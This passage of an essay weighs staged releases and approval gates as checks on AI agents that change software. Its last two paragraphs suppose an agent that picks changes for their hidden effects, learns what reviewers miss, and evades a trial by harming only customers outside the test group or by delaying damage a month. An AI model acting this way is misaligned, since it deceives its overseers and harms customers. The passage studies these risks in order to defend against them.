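Agents suit staged release better than people do in one respect. Splitting a job into small changes and writing a monitoring and recovery plan for each one is tedious, and engineers under pressure may skip it. A company could require an agent to do this work every time. Someone would still have to check the monitoring, since an agent that misunderstood a change might also watch for the wrong effects.

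The biggest difference is that an agent may choose changes because of their hidden effects. The engineers at Meta and Cloudflare made mistakes, and nothing suggests that anyone chose the command or the permissions change because it would pass review. DORA's failure rates and He and colleagues' revert rates also come mostly from people and tools trying to produce working software. These records don't show how often an approval gate would stop an agent that had learned what its reviewers overlook.

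Such an agent could defeat a staged release as well as a dry run. The calculation for the checkout page assumes that harm affects customers at random. If a script harms only customers outside the trial group, the trial will not detect the harm, however many customers it includes. The shop can choose the group at random and hide its membership from the agent, but a script could still wait a month before doing damage. The shop would then have to keep monitoring after the full release and be able to reverse it, or limit what the script can do.
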